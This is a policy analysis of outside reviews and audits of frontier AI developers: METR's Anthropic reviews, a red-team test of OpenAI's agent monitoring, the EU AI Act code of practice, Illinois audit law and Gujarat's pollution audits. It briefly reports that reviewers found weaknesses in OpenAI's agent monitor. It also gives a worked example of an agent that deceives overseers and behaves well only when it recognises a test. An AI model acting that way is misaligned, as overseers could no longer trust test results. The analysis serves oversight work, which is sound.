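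Anthropic's safety policy sets a warning threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Anthropic was less definite in the private version, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but it thought a figure above two was plausible.

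METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. Over a year, a company moving at that rate makes only 11 days' less progress, measured at the old pace, than it would at double the old pace. An auditor who checked the public sentence against this figure would have to approve it, because 1.97 is less than 2. But readers would have learned more if the sentence had said that the pace had roughly doubled and that Anthropic wasn't sure whether it was above or below double.

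METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the warning threshold by then. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR also found that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

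Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. It warned in an amended prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in a second amendment that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

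A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. They also show how much discretion a developer has when it writes a threshold, chooses the measurements and decides when they are convincing. If Anthropic had already met the threshold in mid-July, it took almost four months to declare it, enough time for nearly eight months of progress at twice the old pace.

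The company's financial incentives are mixed. Evidence of rapid progress could attract investors, while crossing a safety threshold could bring more scrutiny and expense. But investors can sue a company that misleads them in a prospectus, so it has a reason to be more careful there than in a voluntary report. Regulators could compare what a developer tells investors with what it tells the public about safety.

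### Testing OpenAI's internal monitoring

OpenAI uses AI agents for its own work and runs a system to monitor them. METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, each sent one researcher to test this system from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The researchers could examine internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they worked on OpenAI's premises under escort, using devices that never left the building.

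The reviewers found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affected the safeguards it was using, and that the findings helped it strengthen the system as it expanded. METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

OpenAI received a full 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. Withholding instructions for evading a monitoring system makes sense. But OpenAI could also redact the summary, and the researchers couldn't independently disclose what it removed. Readers therefore can't tell whether the summary covers the most important findings.

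The summary came out ten weeks after the exercise ended and described the system as it stood on or before 21 July. OpenAI was already expanding the system during the review, so the published findings were partly out of date, as Brundage and colleagues warn. A short follow-up visit to test the fixes would have given readers more information about the system OpenAI was using in October.

Even so, this review was better in one respect than the reviews of Anthropic's written reports, because the researchers tried to defeat a working safeguard. A company can more easily write a persuasive report about a weak safeguard than make that safeguard withstand a skilled attacker. METR's *Featured Research* lists a similar test of Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026.

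### Grading the reviews

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving METR broader access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They still have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. McCandlish says the study of research acceleration began well before this arrangement and is separate from it.

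The levels in the last column of this table are approximate.

| Review | Evidence | Company's control over publication | Closest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment section of Anthropic's August report | The internal report only | Could veto or redact | Below AAL-1 |
| OpenAI's monitoring | Code, documents, some staff and the reviewers' own tests | Could redact without the reviewers disclosing it | AAL-1, with deeper access to one system |
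| Research acceleration at Anthropic | Internal data, surveys and about 15 interviews | Could redact, but METR could disclose it | Between AAL-1 and AAL-2 |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Access similar to that of risk assessment staff | Only narrow redactions, which METR can challenge publicly | Potentially AAL-2 |

The acceleration study had the depth of access that AAL-2 calls for, but it covered a single topic, so treating it as a verdict on Anthropic's safety would be an abstraction error. METR's team inside the company could cover more. None of these arrangements comes close to AAL-4, because in each one the company could hide a damaging record with little risk of the reviewers finding out.

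Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside reviewers. Reviewers in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute in public. Those in the highest tier have similar publication rights and also get the access that METR has. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report.

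Readers told only that "independent experts" reviewed a model can't know which tier the experts were in. Developers could fix this by stating the tier or assurance level whenever they mention an outside review.

### The developer's control over its reviewers

Under these voluntary arrangements, Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, which can bias the results even if every reviewer is honest. If competent reviewers differ in how much risk they consider acceptable, a developer that always picks the most tolerant one will get favourable reviews without asking any reviewer to change its findings. A law that requires an audit, like the one in Illinois, prevents a developer from going without a review but may still let the developer choose the reviewer.

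METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest because it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its reviews. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists independence as a requirement and says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company. But a reviewer that takes no money can still depend on a developer for access. METR's work would be much harder if the leading companies stopped giving it access, and a company doesn't have to give a reason for not inviting a reviewer back. METR still criticized the August report, which suggests that this dependence hasn't silenced it so far.

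Developers also design many of the measurements. For its February report on automated research, Anthropic relied on its own test suites, monitoring for signs of acceleration and staff survey. METR had seen some of this non-public evidence through other work, but it didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report. German banks' risk estimates became too low once capital requirements depended on them, and a developer's tests could similarly understate risk if passing them brought lighter supervision. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define their own measures and criteria, not just confirm results from tests the company selected.

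Reviewers may use the developer's own products to do the review. Anthropic gave METR free AI tokens for the acceleration study, and METR used them mostly for data analysis. A language model may also grade some benchmark tasks. Using the developer's model for simple calculations probably matters little, since someone can repeat them with other software. It matters more if the model grades its successor's answers or searches thousands of logs for misconduct, because it may share the successor's blind spots. An auditor could give a sample of the same material to a competitor's model and to human experts, then investigate any disagreements.

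The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that testing is also becoming less reliable because models increasingly recognise tests. Suppose an AI agent tries to deceive its overseers in 2 percent of real tasks, but recognises 80 percent of tests and behaves well whenever it does. Testers would then see deception in only 0.4 percent of their tests. In 500 tests, they would expect to find two cases instead of ten, and running more tests would not correct the underestimate.

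An outside reviewer who only runs tests has the same problem as the developer, because agents may behave differently when they recognize a test. Records of agents' ordinary work are better evidence, since the agents had less reason to treat that work as a test. A regulator would therefore learn more from access to a developer's internal logs than from running another set of tests on a finished model.

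The developer decides what to withhold. Its reasons may be sound, but a company hiding something embarrassing could give the same ones. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary or redacted version and giving the full report to the board, senior executives and, in some cases, regulators. thezvi goes further and supports having Congress subpoena what Anthropic knows. Either way, someone with no stake in the company could check whether the redactions protect dangerous information or only the company's reputation.

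### The case for letting developers keep some control

Developers' staff have knowledge that an outside reviewer can't easily replace. METR worked closely with the two Anthropic researchers it believed knew the most about measuring the acceleration. They met METR often, collected data and commented on its analysis. METR's view of what might slow Anthropic's progress changed several times as it got more detailed information. A reviewer with legal powers but no help from the staff might have stopped at one of the earlier, mistaken views.

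Secrecy also has benefits. Anthropic argues that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of its computing power and training are commercially sensitive. It proposes that evaluators see this information and publish reasoned conclusions about it. AI companies also worry that reviewers could take what they learn to a rival. Escorting reviewers and having them use company-owned devices reduces that risk without limiting what they may conclude, so these measures are easier to justify than a veto over publication.

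Companies can also assess themselves faster than outsiders can. The acceleration study took about 27 person-weeks, and METR still had to leave important questions open. A developer that waited for a study of this size before every model update would fall behind its competitors. Its own staff can check each update as they build it, while outsiders examine a few important decisions in depth.

The best evidence for self-assessment is that developers sometimes disclose damaging information about themselves. Anthropic showed METR a private report that was less reassuring than its public one, then allowed METR to publish criticism of the difference. Companies might record fewer doubts if they expected to be punished for them, just as American firms worried that regulators would use their environmental audits against them. A regulator could protect candid internal estimates from penalties and still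 punish a company whose public statements contradict those estimates.

A voluntary arrangement lets the developer decide how candid to be in each review. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more open during the negotiations. The terms differed greatly even among METR's reviews. Anthropic could veto one entirely, while OpenAI's redactions to another could remain secret.

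Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the study of whether humans could lose control of AI is still too immature for any of this work to be called an audit. Companies don't make standardised claims about this risk that an outsider could verify, and there is no agreed way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Good scores may only show that the model learned in training to do well on the test.

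Cotra still considers verification and auditing valuable goals, but she objects to opaque judgement because researchers can't develop safety standards from evidence they can't see. This conflicts with Anthropic's case for redaction. Both sides have a point, because publishing everything could speed up a dangerous race, while publishing only conclusions would leave each reviewer's methods untested. Giving the full evidence to a second, independent team would be a reasonable compromise. If the two teams reached different conclusions, the public would at least know how much depended on judgement.

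Some improvements don't have to wait for better science. In October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of redactions and limits on access. A regulator could make these standard terms for every review. It could also require a list of all the tests a developer ran, including those it stopped early, and a record of every request for information that it refused. These requirements would make it much harder for a developer to leave out a test that its model failed, though they would not prove that the model is safe.

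## Self-assessment under the EU's AI Act and code of practice

METR could see only what Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to show it. Since August 2026, an EU regulator has had a legal right to similar evidence. The AI Act still leaves most of the assessment to the developer, and supervision is lighter for developers that sign a voluntary code of practice.

### How the Act divides the work

The Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which mostly means models above the compute threshold described earlier. Their developers must evaluate them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) calls for evaluations "reflecting the state of the art" but doesn't specify any tests.

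*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turned these duties into detailed commitments. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, appointed thirteen experts to draft the code, including Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. Its Safety and Security chapter covers only models with systemic risk.

A developer that signs this chapter first writes a safety framework. The framework must define measurable risk tiers, explain which risks the developer will accept, and describe the safeguards each tier requires. The developer sends the AI Office an unredacted copy. Before releasing a model, it assesses the risks and decides whether they are acceptable. It then files a model report that justifies the decision and gives all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of the model's work from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask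 for more samples, which lets it check the developer's grading.

The code also requires the developer itself to review, at least once a year, whether its framework is adequate and whether it has followed that framework.

| Role | Who has it under the code |
|---|---|
| Writing the standard | Outside experts wrote the code, but the developer sets its own risk tiers and limits |
| Designing the tests | The developer, plus outside evaluators for some risks |
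| Judging whether to release | The developer |
| Keeping the evidence | The developer, which files reports and must produce more on request |

Some of the code's security rules leave less room for judgement. Developers must protect their models against a group comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million. The code lists specific measures, such as multi-factor authentication, and a developer that departs from one must achieve the same goal another way. Like the Pentagon's cybersecurity requirements, these rules are fairly easy for an assessor to check.

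The AI Office can request information, order a developer to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Article 92 of the AI Act also lets the office evaluate a model itself, either to investigate systemic risks or because the information it has is insufficient.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) describes how such an evaluation would work. The Commission can demand the model's weights, its source code and "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". It can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the developer can't see the evaluators' questions and train its next model to answer them. If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they had with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months. This requirement protects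 the experts' independence but could make it harder to appoint the people who know these models best.

In urgent cases, the Commission can stop a release on initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. But the developer doesn't have to file the model report until the day of release, so the AI Office may learn of a problem too late to use this power. Requiring the report a month earlier for any model that reaches a new risk tier would give the AI Office time to act.

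### What signing earns

The European Commission's *General FAQ* promises signatories "increased trust" and says the Commission will "focus its enforcement activities on monitoring their adherence to the code". Developers that don't sign must show in another way how they comply with the Act. They may also face "a larger number of requests for information" and more demands for access to their models.

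A company can get what looks like trusted status just by signing the code of practice, and it can withdraw its signature at any time. It does not need the clean record and site visit that European customs requires before trusting an importer. The Commission trusts signatories because they are transparent about their safety measures, so it already knows more about them. That is a sensible reason to ask them fewer questions, provided somebody checks whether their disclosures are true.

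Until August 2026, the AI Office also treated signatories that hadn't yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. A signatory may still file its full model report up to 15 business days late if "the AI Office considers the Signatory to be acting in good faith" and it supplies an interim report at once. The interim report must justify the release but doesn't have to include the detailed test results, so the public could be using a model for three weeks before the regulator sees those results.

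Samwald and colleagues state that following the code of practice isn't "conclusive evidence" that a developer has met its legal duties, so the AI Office can still act against a signatory.

### When a developer can skip outside evaluators

The code normally requires independent outside evaluators, as well as the developer's own staff, to test a model before release. The evaluators must not depend on the developer financially, and the developer must give them enough access and time. Samwald and colleagues consider 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations.

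One of the two exceptions to the requirement for outside evaluators applies when a developer searches early and still can't find qualified ones. A public call open for 20 business days would count as such a search. A developer that goes without outside evaluators for this reason must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

The other exception covers a "similarly safe or safer model". The developer compares its new model with a reference model, usually one that has been through the full risk assessment and whose report the AI Office has received. The new model qualifies, for a particular risk, if it meets three conditions:

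- The developer doesn't foresee any "materially different systemic risk scenario".
- Its scores on relevant benchmarks are all "lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference model, though the developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no other difference that could materially increase the risk.

The developer of a model that qualifies must still assess its risks and write a report. But the developer can skip the outside tests and doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access after release. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the usual six-monthly update of the report.

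Comparison with a reference model is a better basis for lighter treatment than a company's reputation, because it depends on evidence about the model. But the AI Office only has to have received the reference model's report, not approved it. Models released before the code was published in July 2025 can also serve as references without a full assessment, as long as nobody has reasonable grounds to think their risks are unacceptable.

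Small changes could also add up. Suppose a developer compares each new model with the one before it, and each scores two points higher on a hacking benchmark. After five steps the score has risen ten points, although each step looked minor. The code is unclear on whether a model that had no outside testing can serve as the reference for the next one. The AI Office could close this gap by requiring developers to compare each new model with the last one that outsiders tested.

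### One new model

A hypothetical developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion has signed the code. Outside evaluators tested its current model, A. The developer now wants to release model B, which can work unsupervised for days instead of hours. The code names four risks that every developer must assess.

| Risk | B compared with A | Similarly safe? | Outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Scores 61% instead of 62% | Yes, according to the developer | Not required |
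| Large cyberattacks | Scores 58% instead of 40% | No | Required |
| Loss of human control | Same scores, but works alone for much longer | No | Required |
| Harmful manipulation | Same scores | Yes, according to the developer | Not required |

The first row is debatable. A model that can work for days might also guide someone through a long laboratory project, even if it answers individual biology questions no better than before. The developer has to decide whether this difference is material, and it saves time and money by deciding that it isn't. It must justify the decision in its report, so the AI Office can challenge that decision later.

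The developer advertises for evaluators for four weeks. It finds a qualified team for cyberattacks but nobody for loss of control. The cyber team then tests B for four weeks. The developer widens its safety margin for loss of control, concludes that all the risks are acceptable and releases B. It files its report the same day and explains why no outsider tested B for loss of control.

Suppose instead that the developer had skipped the search and the outside tests to release B eight weeks earlier. If each week of sales is worth €25 million, it would gain €200 million. The largest possible fine is €600 million, so skipping them is profitable if the chance of that fine is below one in three. The real gain would be smaller, because a later release would only have delayed some of those sales, and the AI Office could also restrict the model. But the office would first have to establish that the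 developer had broken the Act itself, since the code is voluntary.

Incident reports depend on what the developer notices. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days of learning that the model was involved, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time. OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face attack from the victim, and its five days would have started only then. The code is also weak on experimental models, because it requires some testing during development but no model report until a model goes on the market.

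### Internal control for high-risk systems

The Act has separate rules for AI systems with sensitive uses, such as hiring, education and border control. In most of these areas, the developer certifies its own system under Article 43 through a procedure called internal control. The developer checks its quality management and technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and no outside body takes part.

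The developer of a biometric system, such as one that identifies people by their faces, can choose to assess the system itself ("internal control") only if it has fully applied official European standards. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an organisation that national authorities have approved to assess such systems. The notified body examines the developer's quality management and documentation, and continues to supervise the developer after the assessment. The developer can usually choose its notified body, but if the system is for the police or immigration authorities, a public authority does the assessment.

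A company that sells software for ranking job applicants could therefore certify itself, while one that sells face recognition without an applicable standard would need a notified body's approval before selling its system. An outside evaluator of a frontier model has no such power, because the developer only has to explain how the evaluator's findings influenced its decision. The EU requires stronger independent approval for some face-recognition systems than for the most capable AI models. One explanation is that frontier models still lack fixed requirements that a notified body could check.

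Neither route has a track record yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), it also expanded the AI Office's enforcement role to cover many AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, as well as those built into very large online platforms. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written before lawmakers agreed on the package, notes that the delay doesn't affect the office's powers over general-purpose models.

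### The first months of enforcement

The European Commission's formal powers to enforce AI Act obligations began on 2 August 2026. By then, the AI Office had spent a year holding informal talks with developers about their compliance. The Commission calls these talks "a first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* and plans to use its formal powers when talks aren't enough.

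The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and post-release monitoring. The Commission didn't name the recipients, but its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data or taken part in the informal talks.

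The first set suggests that the Commission is questioning companies because of what their models can do. This is a good sign, since whether a company has signed the code is a poor guide to how much damage its models could cause. The second set shows that the Commission also chooses companies by their behaviour, as a risk-based inspector would.

When a journalist asked in September about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

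The requests that Mondaq and Mätzler describe come before any evaluation or formal proceedings. They can establish what a developer claims about its safeguards, but the AI Office would have to use its access powers to find out whether the safeguards work.

Most of the leading Western developers have signed the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta isn't on the list. TechInformed noted that the first group of signatories included no Chinese companies. Developers that haven't signed still have to obey the Act, but the AI Office knows less about them, so it may have to spend more of its limited staff time on each one.

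### Objections from industry and doubts about staffing

Meta refused to sign the code because it believes the code restricts innovation, and argued that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Euronews (2025). xAI accepted the safety chapter but criticized the rest of the code as "overreach". The Commission answers that the code is voluntary and adds no duties beyond those in the Act.

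That answer is legally correct but less convincing in practice. The Commission suggests that developers outside the code compare their own measures with it and explain any gaps, so a company that rejects the code may still be judged against it. Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* reports a 2025 warning from lawyers at William Fry of a two-tier system that shields signatories and exposes everyone else to legal risk. The grace period they objected to has ended, but the difference in scrutiny remains. The Commission could defend that difference by showing that signatories supply better evidence. It would be harder to defend if a developer with equally good evidence got more inspections only because it hadn't signed.

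For safety, the most serious weakness is that developers decide how much risk is acceptable. Gallagher's complaint about Anthropic's Californian document, that a company can pass an audit by promising little, applies here too. The code partly addresses this problem by requiring measurable tiers for the four named risks and a detailed justification for every release. The public may see only summaries, but the AI Office gets the full documents, so it could compare developers' limits and question the most lenient, much as bank supervisors compare risk estimates for the same borrower.

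To do this, the AI Office needs enough people who understand the reports. Pour Demain, a think tank, found in a study cited by Lawfare that the office's planned staff and budget looked inadequate, and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission can also bring in outside experts, and it has opened a secure channel for whistleblowers, who may report problems that its own staff would miss.

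METR spent 27 person-weeks studying research acceleration at Anthropic, which gives a rough idea of the work involved. One study of that size every three months at each of the twelve companies that had safety frameworks in May 2025 would take about 1,300 person-weeks a year, or 28 full-time investigators. The AI Office could do this with a staff of 160 alongside its other duties, but only if it can hire enough people with METR's skills. The developers it supervises are trying to hire the same people.

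## The Illinois audit law and who pays the auditor

Illinois will require frontier developers to hire outside auditors starting in 2028, whereas the EU relies mainly on its own officials to check what developers report. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and it is the first in the United States to require such audits. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill, while several technology trade groups opposed it, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026).

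### Which developers need an audit

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires an audit of any company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The revenue total includes affiliates, and the operations total includes later training. Only a handful of models exceeded the compute threshold in mid-2026, but Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

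The revenue test leaves a gap. A start-up could raise $5 billion from investors and train one of the world's most capable models before it had many customers. With revenue of $100 million, it would have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but it wouldn't need a safety framework or an audit.

### What the auditor checks

From January 2028, each large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. The developer must describe its approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally.

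Every year, the auditor checks whether the developer has met these requirements and the others in the same section of the Act. The developer must publish a report with each new model, regularly send the state's emergency management agency a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, and make no materially false statements about its safety measures. The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours is in a different section, so the audit doesn't have to cover it.

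This is a compliance audit, so the auditor doesn't assess whether the framework is adequate. For example, the framework must explain how the developer reviews whether its safeguards are adequate before releasing a model. An auditor can confirm that the review took place, but doesn't have to judge whether its conclusion was right.

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the audit's results.

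The developer must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. The Act doesn't mention private interviews with staff, which METR considers important for outside reviews. The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises, and it can restrict note-taking and forbid the auditor to copy, keep or remove documents. These limits protect the developer's secrets, but they may leave the auditor with little evidence to support its conclusions if someone later questions them.

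In its report, the auditor must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. It must also describe its methods, the information it reviewed and any conflicts of interest. These details help readers judge how much to trust the audit, although the Act sets no minimum assurance level. The lead auditor signs the report.

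The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send that copy to the agency and the state attorney general. It can remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must explain its redactions as far as those concerns allow. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. The developer must keep an unredacted copy, which the attorney general might be able to obtain in a lawsuit, but officials have no routine way to check whether the redactions were justified.

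Only the attorney general can sue for the Act's main penalties, which reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These penalties apply to a developer that skips the audit, misleads the public about its safety measures or breaks its own framework. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $3 million about every 80 minutes, so bad publicity may deter it more than the fine. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor that approves a developer it should have failed.

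California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, impose similar duties but don't require an audit. Large developers must publish and follow a framework, publish reports on new models, and send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Both states can impose fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, and New York's limit rises to $3 million for repeat violations. California also protects whistleblowers and lets them sue over retaliation, according to Wilson Sonsini. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement too, but the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights reports that it disappeared after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

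### How an audit can reward a vague framework

Suppose two developers are about to release similar models. Developer A promises in its framework that two outside teams will each spend 20 working days testing every new model to see whether it can help with biological weapons. Developer B writes that it "may seek outside input where appropriate."

One of A's teams finishes after 12 days because its laboratory expert falls ill, and A releases the model anyway. B does no outside testing.

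| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | 40 team-days of outside testing | Outside input "where appropriate" |
| Testing done | 32 team-days | None |
| Likely audit finding | Material deviation | Compliance |
| Possible fine for a first violation | Up to $1 million | None |

Developer A tested its model far more thoroughly than Developer B, but B gets the better audit. The next year, A's lawyers may suggest replacing "20 working days" with "sufficient time." The Act allows this as long as A publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. A could then cut its testing further and still pass the audit.

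Some developers already write vague commitments. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights quotes a line from one framework, "we may also solicit external expert input", as an example of a commitment that nobody can meaningfully audit. Requiring developers to cover ten subjects limits this vagueness only a little, because a developer can describe its approach to each without committing to much.

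Auditors could make vagueness more visible by reporting how many commitments they could test. If developer A made 40 testable commitments and kept 38, while developer B made 10 and kept them all, readers would see that B passed by promising less. Illinois could recommend this in guidance to auditors. To remove the incentive to be vague entirely, the state would have to set its own minimum requirements, such as a number of days of outside testing.

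### Paying for a good report

An auditor can also make a developer look safer than it is. Illinois doesn't let a developer pay more for a favourable report, but a developer that dislikes a report can hire someone else the next year. Suppose an audit firm earns $500,000 a year in profit from one developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years. A critical report could cost it $2.5 million. Some firms would accept that loss, but developers could end up giving more of the work to firms that wouldn't.

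The best evidence on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 its High Court ordered highly polluting factories to hire auditors, who would measure their pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. As safeguards, the regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years and could bar those that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

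*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the safeguards had largely failed. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average for an audit. Taking the measurements properly at a typical textile factory would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors evidently skipped some of them.

The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 factories. They randomly chose about half of the factories for the new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

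- **Random assignment:** the researchers assigned an auditor to each factory, which had to accept it.
- **Central payment:** auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a pool of money raised for the study.
- **Back-checks:** engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Pay for accuracy:** in the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

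To measure false reporting, the researchers also sent engineers to repeat readings at factories under the old system, without telling the auditors beforehand. Auditors had reported that only 7 percent of these factories exceeded the legal limit for soot and other airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. For 73 percent of the factories, auditors had reported readings just below the limit, where a false reading would look plausible.

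Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit under the old system and about 5 percent under the new one. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems. Duflo and colleagues found that the same auditors reported more truthfully under the new system, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

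J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the factories also cut their pollution by 28 percent, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest ones. Those factories had the most to fear from honest reports because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the electricity or water of about one factory in ten. Honest audits in Illinois might change developers' behaviour less, because the state's fines are small.

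The experiment can't show how much each part contributed, because the researchers introduced the first three together and added the fourth a year later. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If a regulator pays auditors more without checking their work, for example, a factory can still bribe them. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, and factories paid a fixed fee.

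An AI audit differs from a pollution test because two honest auditors may disagree about whether a developer has kept a vague promise. But a second team could easily check whether a particular test took place or whether a manager signed an approval. The Gujarat remedies are therefore better suited to the compliance audits that Illinois requires than to judgements of how dangerous a model is.

### Company auditing after Enron

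The United States chose different remedies after Enron's accounting fraud. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private nonprofit body that inspects the auditors of public companies. Duflo and colleagues note that the board also decides who can do these audits, investigates auditors and can fine them. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audited.

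Public companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it. Gujarat's experience suggests that such a rule wouldn't have been enough. Auditors there filed false reports before the experiment even though a three-year limit was already in place, perhaps because a reputation for leniency could also win them work at other factories.

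| Remedy | Gujarat experiment | US company audits | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else chooses the auditor | Yes, at random | No | No |
| Source of the auditor's pay | Central pool | The company | The developer, regardless of the result |
| Checks on the auditor's work | Repeated readings | Inspections by the oversight board | None |
| Body that can bar bad auditors | Pollution regulator | Oversight board | None |
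| Rules on other business ties | Not part of the experiment | Limits on other services | No financial interests, and disclosure of conflicts |

Illinois adopted the easiest remedies and left out the ones that did most to make auditors independent in Gujarat. The law also doesn't define "financial interest." An accounting firm might earn $2 million from auditing a developer and $20 million from advising it on tax and software. If the advisory contract doesn't count as a financial interest, it could give the firm a strong reason to please its client.

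The Act already makes large developers share the cost of administering it, so Illinois lawmakers could create a central pool by adding the cost of the audits to that fee. Twelve audits at $2 million each would cost $24 million a year. If the covered developers split the bill equally, none would pay more than 0.4 percent of its annual revenue. The agency could then assign each developer an auditor at random from a list of qualified firms, after removing any with a conflict of interest.

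Back-checks would require another change, because a second team can't repeat an auditor's work if the auditor had to leave its notes behind and the developer has since deleted the records. Illinois requires developers to keep the audit report and the information they redact from it, but not all the evidence the auditor examined. Lawmakers could require developers to store that evidence securely on their own premises for several years, so that an inspector could check it without taking confidential information off site.

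### Will there be qualified auditors by 2028?

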